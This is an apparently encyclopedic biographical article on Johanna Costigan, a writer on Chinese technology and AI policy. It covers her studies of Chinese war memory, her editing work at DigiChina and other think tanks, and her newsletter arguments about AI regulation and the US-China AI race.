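# Johanna Costigan, writer on Chinese technology and AI policy: education, career and published work

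## Education, language training and the study of Chinese history

Johanna M. Costigan is an American writer, editor and researcher who covers Chinese technology policy, AI regulation and modern Chinese history. In spring 2026 she was Editor-at-Large at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents, and she writes a newsletter called The Long Game. She studied language and literature before turning to technology, and her student research was about how people in China remember the Second World War.

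### Language study and degrees

In *Welcome to The Long Game*, the first post of her newsletter, Costigan writes that she first went to China in 2012, as a high school student, to study Mandarin in Beijing. She stayed with a host mother and worked out by trial and error how to say that she supported Obama. Two years later, as a college freshman, she returned to study Mandarin in Qingdao, at Qingdao University, according to DigiChina's biography. Two years after that, she backpacked through Yunnan, in the south-west, with a friend. The post is undated, but she discusses Netflix's *3 Body Problem* in it as a new release, so she must have written it in the spring of 2024.

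Costigan studied at Bard College, a liberal arts college in New York State, with a double major in East Asian Studies, focusing on Chinese language and literature, and Written Arts, Bard's creative writing programme. The Paulson Institute, where she later worked, lists the same two subjects. She graduated in 2017, according to a biography that New America, a Washington think tank, published while she was at Oxford.

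She then spent two years as a Writing and Speaking Fellow at NYU Shanghai, New York University's campus in China. NYU Shanghai's *Writing and Speaking Fellowship* brochure describes fellows as tutoring students, teaching workshops, and pursuing their own research and creative projects. Costigan's projects followed her two majors fairly closely. She spent the first year writing and translating poetry and the second researching China's memorials of the Second Sino-Japanese War, which began in full in 1937 and became part of the Second World War.

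According to DigiChina, Costigan also completed the Inter-University Program at Tsinghua University in Beijing, an intensive Mandarin course for students who already have a good grounding and want to read, discuss and do research in Chinese. DigiChina gives no year, and Costigan leaves the program out of her own account, which goes straight from Shanghai to Oxford. She made her first post-pandemic trip to China in early 2024, so if she attended in person, it was either before the pandemic or after that trip.

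Oxford's MSc in Contemporary Chinese Studies is a taught master's degree on the politics, economy and society of present-day China, with training in research methods and a dissertation. Her biographies don't include the dates of her degree. She probably started in the autumn of 2019 or not long after, since her fellowship probably ended in 2019 and COVID disrupted her dissertation research.

### The dissertation and the first articles

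At Oxford, Costigan planned to study how far, if at all, people absorbed the state's account of Japan's invasion and the Second World War from museum exhibits. When the fieldwork was cancelled because of COVID, she turned to Douban, a Chinese site where users rate and discuss books, films and music (she calls it a "nerdy platform"). Her dissertation became a study of what people on Chinese social media wrote about China's role in the war.

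In a museum, a researcher knows which story visitors have just seen and can ask what they made of it. On Douban, users choose the topic and argue among themselves, which may get closer to what they think without a curator's influence. But they are a bookish, self-selected group and their posts are moderated, so an opinion may be missing from the site because nobody holds it or because someone deleted it.

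Costigan also wrote an essay on the same subject for general readers, *Who Controls the Past Controls the Future*. The title comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to its subtitle, the essay deals with how memories of the war are contested on the Chinese internet. It probably dates from late 2020, because the Los Angeles Review of Books China Channel listed it just above a review of Rana Mitter's *China's Good War* and a translated memoir whose Chinese original appeared in September of that year.

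She opens the essay with how the Chinese Communist Party handled two other episodes. In 1981 the Party issued a resolution on its own history that blamed the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that began in 1966, on Mao Zedong and the Gang of Four, the radical leaders around him. Costigan argues that by narrowing the blame to a few people, the Party excused countless complicit citizens and freed them to pursue economic reform. After the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the Party kept silent, and children went from kindergarten through college without learning what it had done.

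In September 2019 Costigan took part in a discussion at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, on why the FBI was questioning Americans who had studied at the Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University. Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs lists her as an author, in a note from her time at Oxford. New America also lists SupChina and Nüvoices as outlets for her work, and mentions a place on the global editorial team of Young China Watchers. By June 2023 her ChinaFile biography listed digital governance and "modern history and contested memory" among her subjects.

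### Why the Party cares about the war

The Communist Party very much wants people to remember the war against Japan, unlike the Cultural Revolution or Tiananmen. Its difficulty is that it presents itself as the saviour of the nation but has to share credit for the war with the rival it later overthrew. The Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT), governed China during the war under Chiang Kai-shek, and its troops took the brunt of the invasion. The Communists then beat the Nationalists in a civil war and founded the People's Republic in 1949, and Chiang's government retreated to Taiwan.

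Xi Jinping has put a lot of work into that story. According to Vincent Chang of Leiden University, within three years of becoming the Party's general secretary in 2012, Xi created two new days of remembrance, presided over an unprecedented parade at Tiananmen Square, and extended the war's official length from eight years to fourteen by moving its start from 1937 back to Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931.

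Costigan's interest in this history extends beyond the war. Most of her first newsletter post is an essay on Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which begins in the Cultural Revolution, and on Netflix's adaptation of it. In the novel, students beat a physicist to death at Tsinghua while his wife joins in the denunciation. His daughter, Ye Wenjie, ends up in a labour camp until the Party decides it needs her scientific skills and recruits her to a secret base. She later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Costigan thinks Ye is driven to this by the cruelty and by how readily people gloss over it, which disturbs her just as much. Her mother never apologises, and her mother's new husband tells her not to "pursue old historical debts". Netflix cut that storyline, moved much of the action to Oxford and made many of the Chinese characters foreign. In Costigan's view, the series explains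 Ye's despair far less fully than the novel does.

She uses this to defend some of the Chinese viewers who complained. Li Yuan, a *New York Times* columnist, had taken their reactions as a sign of what censorship and indoctrination do to public opinion. Costigan grants that some complaints were better than others, but thinks the story happens "within and because of" the meeting of China's modern history with state-led science, so removing China removes the plot. She also links her two fields, writing that the party-state could, then as now, tighten limits on political expression while it ordered and paid for scientific exploration. Near the end she compares a billionaire in the novel, who gives up on humanity and sides with the aliens, to the technology industry's longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and, as she puts it, both warn of an AI apocalypse and work towards one.

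### The 80th anniversary

Costigan returned to the memorials in 2025, the 80th anniversary of the end of the war. In *War Memorials put the Party Front and Center for 80th Anniversary*, published on 28 February in the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, Costigan (2025) argues that the Party was using the occasion to promote a distorted history and stoke patriotism. She focuses on one museum, the Songhu Memorial Hall in Baoshan, a district on the outskirts of Shanghai where Chinese soldiers fought the invading Japanese army and lost.

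When she visited in 2019, the exhibit largely omitted the wartime tensions between Nationalists and Communists and played down the Nationalists' share of the defence. It presented Chiang as a secondary figure to Mao. By January 2025, the local commemorations left out the Nationalists entirely. The memorial honoured "all the revolutionary martyrs and compatriots" who gave their lives, without mentioning the party most of the soldiers served. It also announced a new collection of artefacts to show the Communists' "pivotal role" in the victory, along with physical evidence of Japanese crimes.

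The comparison is suggestive but loose. She sets a permanent exhibit from 2019 beside ceremonies and announcements from 2025, when the museum was being upgraded and had not yet reopened. "Compatriots" could also include Nationalist soldiers without naming them. Costigan partly allows for this, since she describes a narrative of "Chinese" efforts that does not distinguish between parties. She argues that this vagueness helps the Communists, because once the war is treated as the whole nation's, the party that now speaks for the nation can put itself at the centre.

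The stronger part of the article is her history of the official memory, in which Beijing gives others more or less credit depending on what it wants from them. Under Mao, with the civil war still fresh, the Party wrote the Nationalists out; she cites the historian Parks M. Coble on a mandated narrative that consigned everyone else to "historical oblivion". What scholars call the "new remembering" began in the early to mid-1990s. The Party was trying to improve relations with Taiwan, and after Tiananmen it needed a source of national pride, so it let Nationalist soldiers back into the story. This lasted into Xi's first years, and in 2013 surviving Nationalist veterans got state pensions. Costigan doubts that generosity had much to do with the change, which she sees as partly a way to support China's growing claims in the region and stir up tension with Japan. She writes that official histories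 rarely mention American help, but that Xi brings up the Flying Tigers, the volunteer American pilots who fought for China, when he wants warmer relations with Washington.

She links the commemorations to national security. In 2015, the 70th anniversary, China passed its National Security Law and held its first Victory Day parade. In September 2024, ahead of the 80th, the legislature amended the National Defense Education Law. According to an explainer she quotes, defense education in schools should raise students' awareness of military service. Costigan infers that officials probably time such measures to fall near major anniversaries. She hedges this inference, and two examples nine years apart are weak evidence for it. She bases her wider claim, that the Party wants to use wartime memory to prepare the public for a long contest with the United States and its allies, more on the content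 of the lessons than on their timing.

Much of her evidence is local and fairly mundane. Baoshan's schools put on "immersive performances and debates" about the district's war. Academics from ten Shanghai universities joined a lecture series. Its first event presented the city as the birthplace of Chinese Communism and its wartime past as one of its "red resources", which obscures the fact that Shanghai spent most of the war under Japanese occupation. The memorial is a stop on a renovated riverside walking route, and it has partnered with China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, to host "red culture" education and Party-building work for local firms. The authorities promote this "red tourism", or travel to sites of Party history, as good for local economies as well as for patriotism.

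Nearly all of this comes from official notices and Shanghai newspapers, which are good evidence of what the Party wants people to think but not of whether anyone thinks it, the question Costigan had taken to Oxford. The article's only real evidence on that question comes from the vice principal of a Baoshan school, who said that pupils had previously shown only an obligatory interest in wartime history. Costigan also cites a seventh-grader who suggests the opposite. At a ceremony in September 2024, the girl reportedly credited the country's peaceful life to the heroic struggle of its "revolutionary predecessors", though she may only have been saying what was expected there.

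The anniversary events peaked on 3 September, when China held its largest military parade ever. Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* focused on the new weapons and the guests, most prominently Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, and called the day a litmus test for Xi's "circle of friends". Ten days later, Costigan argued against that sort of emphasis in a newsletter post, *Xi's Military Parade Really Was About History*. She warned that observers rushing to spot shifting alliances risked overlooking "one of the Party's most important tools".

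Her February article already contains most of the support needed for such a claim. The parade marks a victory won four years before the People's Republic was founded, but the troops in it belong to the Communist Party's army, so the ceremony gives the Party credit for the victory. MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, likewise found that Xi had linked the 1945 victory to the authority of today's Party and glossed over the Nationalists' rule until 1949. During that season's wave of historical revision, one article complained that American research on the war had "drifted". Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, traced its author to an institute run by China's Ministry of State Security.

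History and alliances may not be competing explanations. Brookings' *Military parades and memory wars* treats the Chinese and Russian parades as a shared effort to use the past to reimagine the international order, and MERICS reads Xi's version of the war as a justification for opposing American dominance. On that view, Putin's presence on the rostrum was part of the historical argument. Xi's words that day are also slightly at odds with what Costigan had written in February about the missing Allies. He spoke of a joint struggle with "anti-fascist allies and peoples across the world", though he did not name the United States in that phrase.

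## Research and editing posts, from the Asia Society to DigiChina

After Oxford, Costigan worked for several American organisations that study China, mostly as an editor. The clearest early record is of her work in the Center for China Analysis at the Asia Society Policy Institute, the think tank of the New York-based Asia Society.

The Center for China Analysis opened in 2022. It takes what it calls an "inside-out" approach and prioritizes Chinese-language sources. That probably suited Costigan, who had based her dissertation on posts from Douban. The center takes no institutional positions on policy, so its researchers publish their opinions as their own.

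ChinaFile describes Costigan as a former Junior Fellow at the center, while her author page at Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers, calls her a researcher. Both could be right, since "Junior Fellow" is a rank and "researcher" describes the work. ChinaFile's biography was last updated on 7 June 2023 and already listed her as a former fellow, so she spent at most about a year and a half at the center. She was probably still there in March 2023, when Project Syndicate published the only commentary it lists under her name.

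That commentary, *What's Next for Fintech?*, came out on 13 March 2023. In it, Costigan and others consider what recent developments would mean for innovation in financial services. In November 2022, she joined a ChinaFile discussion about whether China's zero-COVID policy was starting to end, after workers at an iPhone plant in Zhengzhou fled a lockdown of some 200,000 employees.

ChinaFile published her essay *China's Vision for World Order* on 7 December 2023, after she had left the center. It opens with a triumphant Xi Jinping speaking that October to leaders from Asia, Africa, Latin America, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The occasion was the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. Costigan returned to China's appeal outside the West in 2026, when she wrote about Chinese AI diplomacy for DigiChina.

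### Jeffrey Ding on innovation and diffusion

Also in 2023, Costigan interviewed Jeffrey Ding for ChinaFile. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had just published a paper on how to measure a country's scientific and technological power. In her introduction, Costigan writes that "beating China" at science and technology had become a key driver of American government. She says this competition helped motivate the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and the Inflation Reduction Act.

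Ding distinguishes a state's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread those breakthroughs through a wide range of productive processes. He thinks analysts look too much at innovation capacity, partly because governments and researchers already track patents, publications and research budgets, while figures on how widely firms use a technology take a lot more work to collect.

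Ding argues that this matters because a country gets economic strength from a technology by using it widely, whoever invented it. His example is the United States in the late 19th century. The best American students went to Germany, and other countries led in fields such as chemical engineering. Anyone ranking countries by Nobel Prizes or advanced research institutes would have underrated the United States. But American industry was better at applying new methods across many processes, and he says that an assessment based on diffusion would have predicted the country's rise.

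Ding thinks China has the opposite profile, so the same rankings overrate it. He told Costigan that the consensus "significantly overstates" China's capability in science and technology. His example was a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, that put China ahead of the United States in 37 of 44 technologies. All 44 scores measured innovation, and Ding doubted the result even as a measure of innovation.

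Ding had argued in his paper that American breakthroughs spread quickly because university research was close to commerce. Costigan asked him why research wouldn't spread just as quickly in China, where government and industry are also close. Ding answered that the government is the bottleneck. Much Chinese research takes place in state institutions, and the channels from universities to companies are weaker, whereas American law makes it fairly easy to turn university research into a startup. As evidence, he said that the share of AI papers with at least one author from a university and one from a company is much smaller in China than in the United States or Europe. He added that Chinese AI companies were trying to fix this by setting up laboratories in universities.

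The history is good evidence that innovation rankings can mislead, but the evidence about China is thinner. Joint authorship measures one channel between universities and industry, and a factory can adopt a technology without anyone there co-writing a paper with a professor. Ding himself says systematic figures on diffusion are hard to get, so it is hard to know how large the overstatement is.

Chinese policy also puts a lot of weight on adoption. In a 2025 edition of DigiChina's *Forum*, a series of brief specialist comments on new developments, the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China sees its competition with the United States as one it can win through AI adoption, instead of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across most mental work. The policy may not achieve widespread adoption, but if it does, China will start to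 do better by Ding's own measure, and Americans who watch only the most advanced models will be slow to notice.

Costigan also asked about the military side, quoting Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had described export controls on China as "narrowly focused" on technology that could tilt the military balance. Ding thought the administration was too preoccupied with keeping a lead in innovation, as if the contest were about who built "the biggest and baddest autonomous weapon". Based on how armies adopted electricity, he expected AI's largest military effects to take decades, as it spread through logistics, decryption, targeting and intelligence. A broad supply of AI engineers would therefore help the United States more than denying China the best weapon. The timescale depends heavily on the comparison with electricity, but armies can copy software much faster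 than they could install electrical equipment piece by piece.

Finally, she asked why analyses based on innovation are tempting and dangerous. Ding recalled the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist, wasting money and fueling an arms race. He suspected that some people in the US government privately agreed with him that assessments of China were inflated, but thought exaggeration was necessary to get policies passed. He considered that a dangerous precedent, because exaggeration can justify bad policies as easily as sound ones.

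### MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute

By October 2024 Costigan was Senior Editor at MacroPolo, the China think tank of the Paulson Institute, which former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson founded. She had probably started late that summer or in the autumn, since the biography published with her August 2024 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations doesn't mention the post. According to MacroPolo, she worked with analysts on research about politics, the economy, technology and energy, from brainstorming to publication.

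MacroPolo closed after eight years. In an undated notice on its archived site, it said the Paulson Institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programmes while continuing to "diversify its scope". Costigan stayed at the institute and became Associate Director of Research. She held that title by 5 May 2025, when she used it in a DigiChina newsletter about the *Forum*.

The new job followed the institute's change of direction. The Paulson Institute describes her as writing on biodiversity, green finance and conservation, and as using her Chinese and her experience of US-China relations to help the executive director diversify the institute's work. She also managed research projects and outside partnerships, and worked with the communications department to circulate research and policy news. She continued to write about AI regulation elsewhere. The institute doesn't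 say whether or when she left, but DigiChina's current biography lists it among the places where she has worked.

The same list includes the United Nations, Trivium China (a firm that researches Chinese policy for clients), the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries) and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. It is hard to tell how substantial these jobs were, and some were probably short or freelance. The Paulson Institute's biography mentions "editorial and research roles" at the first three, the National Committee's mentions "writing and editing projects", and DigiChina's mentions editing on projects related to Chinese technology. None of the three biographies dates the jobs or names the UN body she worked for.

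### DigiChina

DigiChina has been publishing since 2017. One of its first major translations was of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the Chinese government's goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030. The project began at New America and became a joint venture with Stanford in June 2019. All its new work has appeared at Stanford since March 2021, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). DigiChina says the Ford Foundation is now its main funder.

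Costigan's connection with DigiChina goes back almost to her student days. Its first special report, on AI policy and China, included a set of her interviews in October 2019, and DigiChina put them online separately the following January. For *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development*, Costigan (2020) interviewed people who had come to the subject from quite different directions. One of them was Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, who was already saying that "no one does AI evaluation well". He said that national AI capability was too fuzzy a concept and that it was better to specify what one was comparing, such as products or the basic software underneath them.

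Costigan asked Ding about the common claim that Chinese people don't care about privacy. He said polls showed that the great majority of Chinese internet users were concerned about AI and privacy, and he found something dehumanising in the assumption that they willingly went along with surveillance.

Costigan suggested to Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch three explanations for the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang: the Party's fear of losing control, a particular bias against Uyghurs, or a trial run for the rest of China. Wang thought it was a bit of each. She said the new technology replaced older controls, such as household registration, work units and personal files, which had weakened once people began to work for private companies. She warned that the methods could spread, and noted that US laws were not keeping up with the country's collection of biometric data.

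The other two interviews dealt with weapons and ethics. Costigan observed that financiers had been willing to take risks with trading algorithms and asked Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, whether armed forces would take similar risks. Scharre thought defence organisations underestimated the risk of accidents with their own systems. He also pointed out that China had endorsed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and had defined such weapons so narrowly that nothing would count as one. Danit Gal, who studied AI ethics in East Asia, complained that foreigners read China's 2017 plan as a bid to control the world. Some Chinese researchers Gal had met wanted to build conscious AI because they feared that a machine without consciousness wouldn't care about people.

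She later became DigiChina's Managing Editor, though DigiChina doesn't say when. Biographies from August and October 2024 mention earlier work there, so she may have held the post before she joined MacroPolo. She could equally have done smaller jobs for DigiChina in those years and become Managing Editor after May 2025.

Costigan's contribution to that month's *Forum* concerned a Politburo study session on AI, at which Xi had called for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. She traced the phrase through other official writing. A single *People's Daily* article from mid-March used it to describe the redefining of "the boundaries of human wisdom", the upgrading of traditional industries and changes in AI systems themselves. She also found it in predictions that administrative law would move from "fuzzy" judgments to "scientific and intelligent decision-making". She concluded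 that Beijing's idea of the shift includes what Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI mean by it, but gives more room to economic and legal uses.

Costigan then went further, writing that policymakers appeared "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided that whatever was eventually called AGI was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Many people assume instead that the Party would never permit AGI, for fear of being unable to control it. She based her conclusion on the phrase "paradigm shift", which is weak evidence of officials' attitude to AGI if they also use it about administrative law. In the same edition, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the official account of the session didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models.

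Costigan's more modest prediction, that Beijing would promote advanced AI while looking for ways to govern it, has held up better. In his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi backed further AI development and open-source models. He also mentioned "loss of control", and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati was not sure, though, that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by the term as AI safety researchers abroad do.

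Costigan signed her entry in that edition as Editor-at-Large. She had held the title since at least April, when DigiChina's *People* listed her and the editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, as the only two people on the masthead. DigiChina still listed her as Editor-at-Large in late November 2026.

She wrote about China's efforts to win over developing countries. One government plan issued around the conference promised "global public scientific goods" to the Global South, and an initiative on AI agents had a section on respecting different models of governance. Xi said AI should not erode "the diversity of world civilizations". Costigan expected Washington to dismiss such language, but thought it was aimed at the many countries that have no leading AI laboratory and fear exclusion from the new economy.

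She also doubted that China would keep these promises when they conflicted with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, its ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing should welcome this under Xi's stated principle, but Costigan found it hard to imagine that it would. Taiwan is an especially hard test, however, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and a government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably expect better treatment. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China used a more practical measure in the same edition. She was waiting to see whether a broader range of countries joined the new AI organisation China had set up in Shanghai.

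Costigan also belongs to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society. Membership is open to academics, journalists, civil society researchers and community scientists, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. The coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, says in Tech Policy Press' *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition* that it takes a broad view of who counts as independent but excludes employees of technology companies. In 2026 the coalition was in court in the United States, in a case it brought over visa denials and deportations of researchers, and its members intervened in a European case about access to platforms' data.

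## Forbes, The Long Game and her arguments about AI

Costigan published much of her writing on AI outside the institutions that employed her, some of it in her own newsletter. By spring 2024, she was describing herself as "a regular contributor of news analysis" for Forbes, on China's science and technology policy and its technological competition with the United States. Forbes contributors publish under their own names on its website but are not on its staff. Her author notes don't say when she began. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations still described her as a regular contributor in August 2024. DigiChina now lists Forbes only as one of the outlets she has written for, so she may have stopped or cut back.

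In 2024 she also listed work in Nikkei Asia, Foreign Policy, The Diplomat, L'Atelier, the Mekong Review of Books and Rest of World. DigiChina also lists WIRED, MIT Technology Review and the Australian Financial Review. None of those three appears in her 2024 biographies, so she probably wrote for them later.

### The newsletter

Costigan started The Long Game to write about subjects that "powers, editors" weren't particularly interested in publishing. She promised that her posts would not always connect to how China is "big, scary, or weird", and that some would leave out American politics. She also planned to cover how AI regulation affects competition between China and the United States, including the different part that intellectual property plays in each country.

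AI soon became the newsletter's main subject. Of the twelve posts Costigan published between mid-August 2025 and late March 2026, nine were about AI, and Trump's name was in two of the headlines. In *AI is Not Bringing Another "China Shock"*, she rejected a comparison with the American factory jobs lost to Chinese imports and told readers to "stop assuming young Americans are helpless". The newsletter is free, and Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists *The Long Game* as weekly, but the 38 issues it had counted by early March 2026 average one every two or three weeks. As of 2 April 2026, her latest post was from 24 March.

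In the archive for those months, she credits an earlier publisher only once, for an essay from Kernel magazine, so it is unclear whether posts such as *China Is Beating Trump In The Race To Deploy Real-World AI* (November 2025) also ran on Forbes.

### Copyright and the courts

The National Committee recorded its interview with Costigan on 15 August 2024. The interview covered how American and Chinese AI policies diverge and where the two countries could cooperate. One question was who owns an artwork that an artist designs with an AI tool.

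Chinese courts disagree about that. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes a case in which the People's Court in Zhangjiagang held that copyright protects only concrete, original expression. The court treated prompts as abstract ideas, so typing one into an AI system earns no protection by itself. An artist who does more than write a prompt, for instance by reworking the image afterwards, might still get protection.

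Costigan wrote about the courts again in September 2025 in *Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation*, a post about Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. She wrote that the city's courts were trying to keep generative AI "in line" while encouraging its local development. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court had done both that August, when it issued guidance on intellectual property in AI. MLex's *Hangzhou court's new guidelines target IP challenges in AI development* (2025) connected the guidance to the city's ambition to become a national AI hub. The guidance asked for clear standards on copyright and trade secrets, and warned against using "technological neutrality" (roughly, the defence that a tool is not to blame for its uses) to ignore risks to the public. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) reported that the same court had given Zhejiang province's first judgment on a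 commercial use of AI, in a case about AI-generated fake content.

Hangzhou is good evidence that a city can regulate AI and still have a thriving industry, but weaker evidence for the claim in Costigan's headline that a hub *needs* regulation. DeepSeek became famous months before the court issued its guidance, although national AI rules already applied to the company.

The Kernel essay, which Costigan republished in December 2025, is about generative AI and copyright in China. Her bluntest remark on copyright is in *Why Do We Need AGI?*, a newsletter post from about March 2025, where she wrote that OpenAI "stole the contents of the Internet" to create its models and then "hilariously" accused DeepSeek of mining its data. She was pointing out hypocrisy more than making a legal argument, and AI companies dispute that training on copyrighted work is theft. OpenAI told the Trump administration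 that beating China was a reason to roll back copyright restrictions on training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### The "because China" argument

*Why Do We Need AGI?* begins on a flight to New York, where Costigan noticed an advertisement on CNN about American innovation under threat from China. The American Edge Project had paid for it. She describes the project as a Meta-backed group that works against technology regulation and antitrust enforcement "for one reason: China". An affiliated foundation lets the project raise money for advertisements without disclosing all its funders. Soon after the project launched in 2019, ten digital rights and transparency organisations called on it to disband.

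She then watched more of the group's advertisements. In one, Edward from Seattle says that AI has strengthened his small coffee company, without explaining how. He complains that some politicians are "creating unnecessary fear about AI" and says this will help China leap ahead. Costigan found it "slightly inconceivable" that he worried so much about Chinese AI. In another, Tammy, a grandmother of nine, looks at her iPad and shakes her head over foreign censorship. A third, *Must Win*, turns red halfway through and shows the photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Costigan thought the photograph "highly misplaced".

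The advertisements use what she calls the "because China" argument, that the United States must not regulate or slow AI because China would then get ahead. Part of Costigan's reply is that AI executives want investment to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and having an enemy helps them get it. She says the industry wants unlimited support for something "which we can't define" but which America must control no matter what. She adds that if the lobbying against regulation succeeds, "one or two billionaires" will control the result, rather than the US government.

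She had made a similar complaint a year earlier about longtermism, which she said "conveniently" lets technology companies carry on as before with more money. But she also uses the industry's own warnings to defend the politicians in Edward's advertisement, noting that the makers of AI describe it as capable of ending human civilisation. She doesn't say whether she believes this, though her defence hardly depends on it, because a company that issues such warnings is badly placed to object to oversight.

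Examples in Transformer, a publication about AI, support much of what she says about motive. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The earliest example about AGI is from 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

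The same reporting complicates Costigan's account, because companies have used the race story to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Transformer also accepts that some people who tell the story believe it.

Meta's interest in an argument doesn't make it wrong, and there is a serious case that the rivalry is real. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its report to Congress, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially where the first to arrive keeps an advantage. Xi Jinping spoke in similar terms in 2018, when, according to the China Media Project, he told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological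 competition and would have a "lead goose effect", after the bird that sets the path at the front of the V. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further, arguing that Chinese developers closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest and with its help, often by "highly suspicious means".

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a more careful version. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked him whether the leading American companies were in a prisoner's dilemma with China, where both sides would gain by holding back but neither trusts the other to do it. Sheehan said the dilemma was real, but he doubted that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate permanently. He said nuclear security specialists also had trouble accepting that idea.

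There is a rivalry, but the argument in Edward's advertisement also depends on regulation causing the United States to lose it. The best evidence on that comes from China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. It has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations, and companies must vet their training data and models extensively before release. Carnegie doesn't credit the rules with China's progress or think Washington should simply copy them, but the evidence still counts against the advertisement because the rules didn't prevent that progress.

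This answers the claim that any oversight would give China the lead. It doesn't settle whether America could safely pause or cap its most advanced models, since China's companies caught up under rules that required vetting rather than a halt. Thompson says he often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Costigan's objections to American Edge don't address that argument, which depends on what Beijing wants from AI, a question she took up the following year.

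In December 2025, she published *"China" Remains AI Firms' Preferred Excuse To Downplay AI Safety*. She thought the risks of AI were becoming clearer as people were "inundated" with it, and asked whether "but China" would remain a strong enough argument against regulation. The industry evidently still thought the argument worth funding. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million, according to Transformer. Part of its purpose is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

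### Slop and human-like chatbots

Several of Costigan's posts that winter covered what Chinese regulators were doing. In *Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?*, from February 2026, she wrote that AI-generated content is "by nature in tension with a controlled cyberspace". Slop is the low-quality material that AI tools mass-produce online. Every government has some reason to dislike it, but it is a particular problem for one that tries to control what people read, because AI tools can write without limit.

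China's main tool is labelling AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its final rules on 14 March 2025, and they took effect that September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The rules require explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are embedded in a file's data. The regulator also issued a mandatory technical standard for applying the labels.

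Enforcement has been harder. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* finds that companies comply to varying degrees and that technical problems continue further down the supply chain. Regulators try to keep violations within a tolerable range and rely on repeated campaigns to deter any beyond it. On that account, the answer to Costigan's question is that Beijing is containing slop but not winning.

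On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, meaning products that behave like a person, and invited comments until 25 January. Costigan wrote about the measures the same day in *Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You*, highlighting their attempt to deal with "addiction" to human-like products. AI companions are the obvious example. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes them as chatbots built for personalised and emotionally intense conversation, which users can customise down to intimate and sometimes sexualised details.

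The draft seems to have become law in some form. Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal systems, includes anthropomorphic AI services in China's current regulatory framework, and by June 2026 Carnegie was listing psychological harm to users among the things Chinese AI regulation covers.

These rules support Costigan's case against American Edge, because China wants to lead in AI and still restricts what its companies may sell. But Carnegie notes that China's first AI regulations were mainly meant to stop AI from disrupting censorship. An American legislator could borrow the labels or the protections for lonely users fairly easily, but the vetting of training data would be far harder to separate from its political purpose.

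### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

On 24 March 2026 Costigan published *AGI Later, AI Prudence Now*, subtitled "Beijing is not on board with the race to AGI, however defined." Six months earlier, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) had expressed a similar view, calling the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative." Costigan's position is compatible with her suggestion in 2025 that Chinese officials tacitly supported AGI, since a government can welcome a technology without hurrying to build it.

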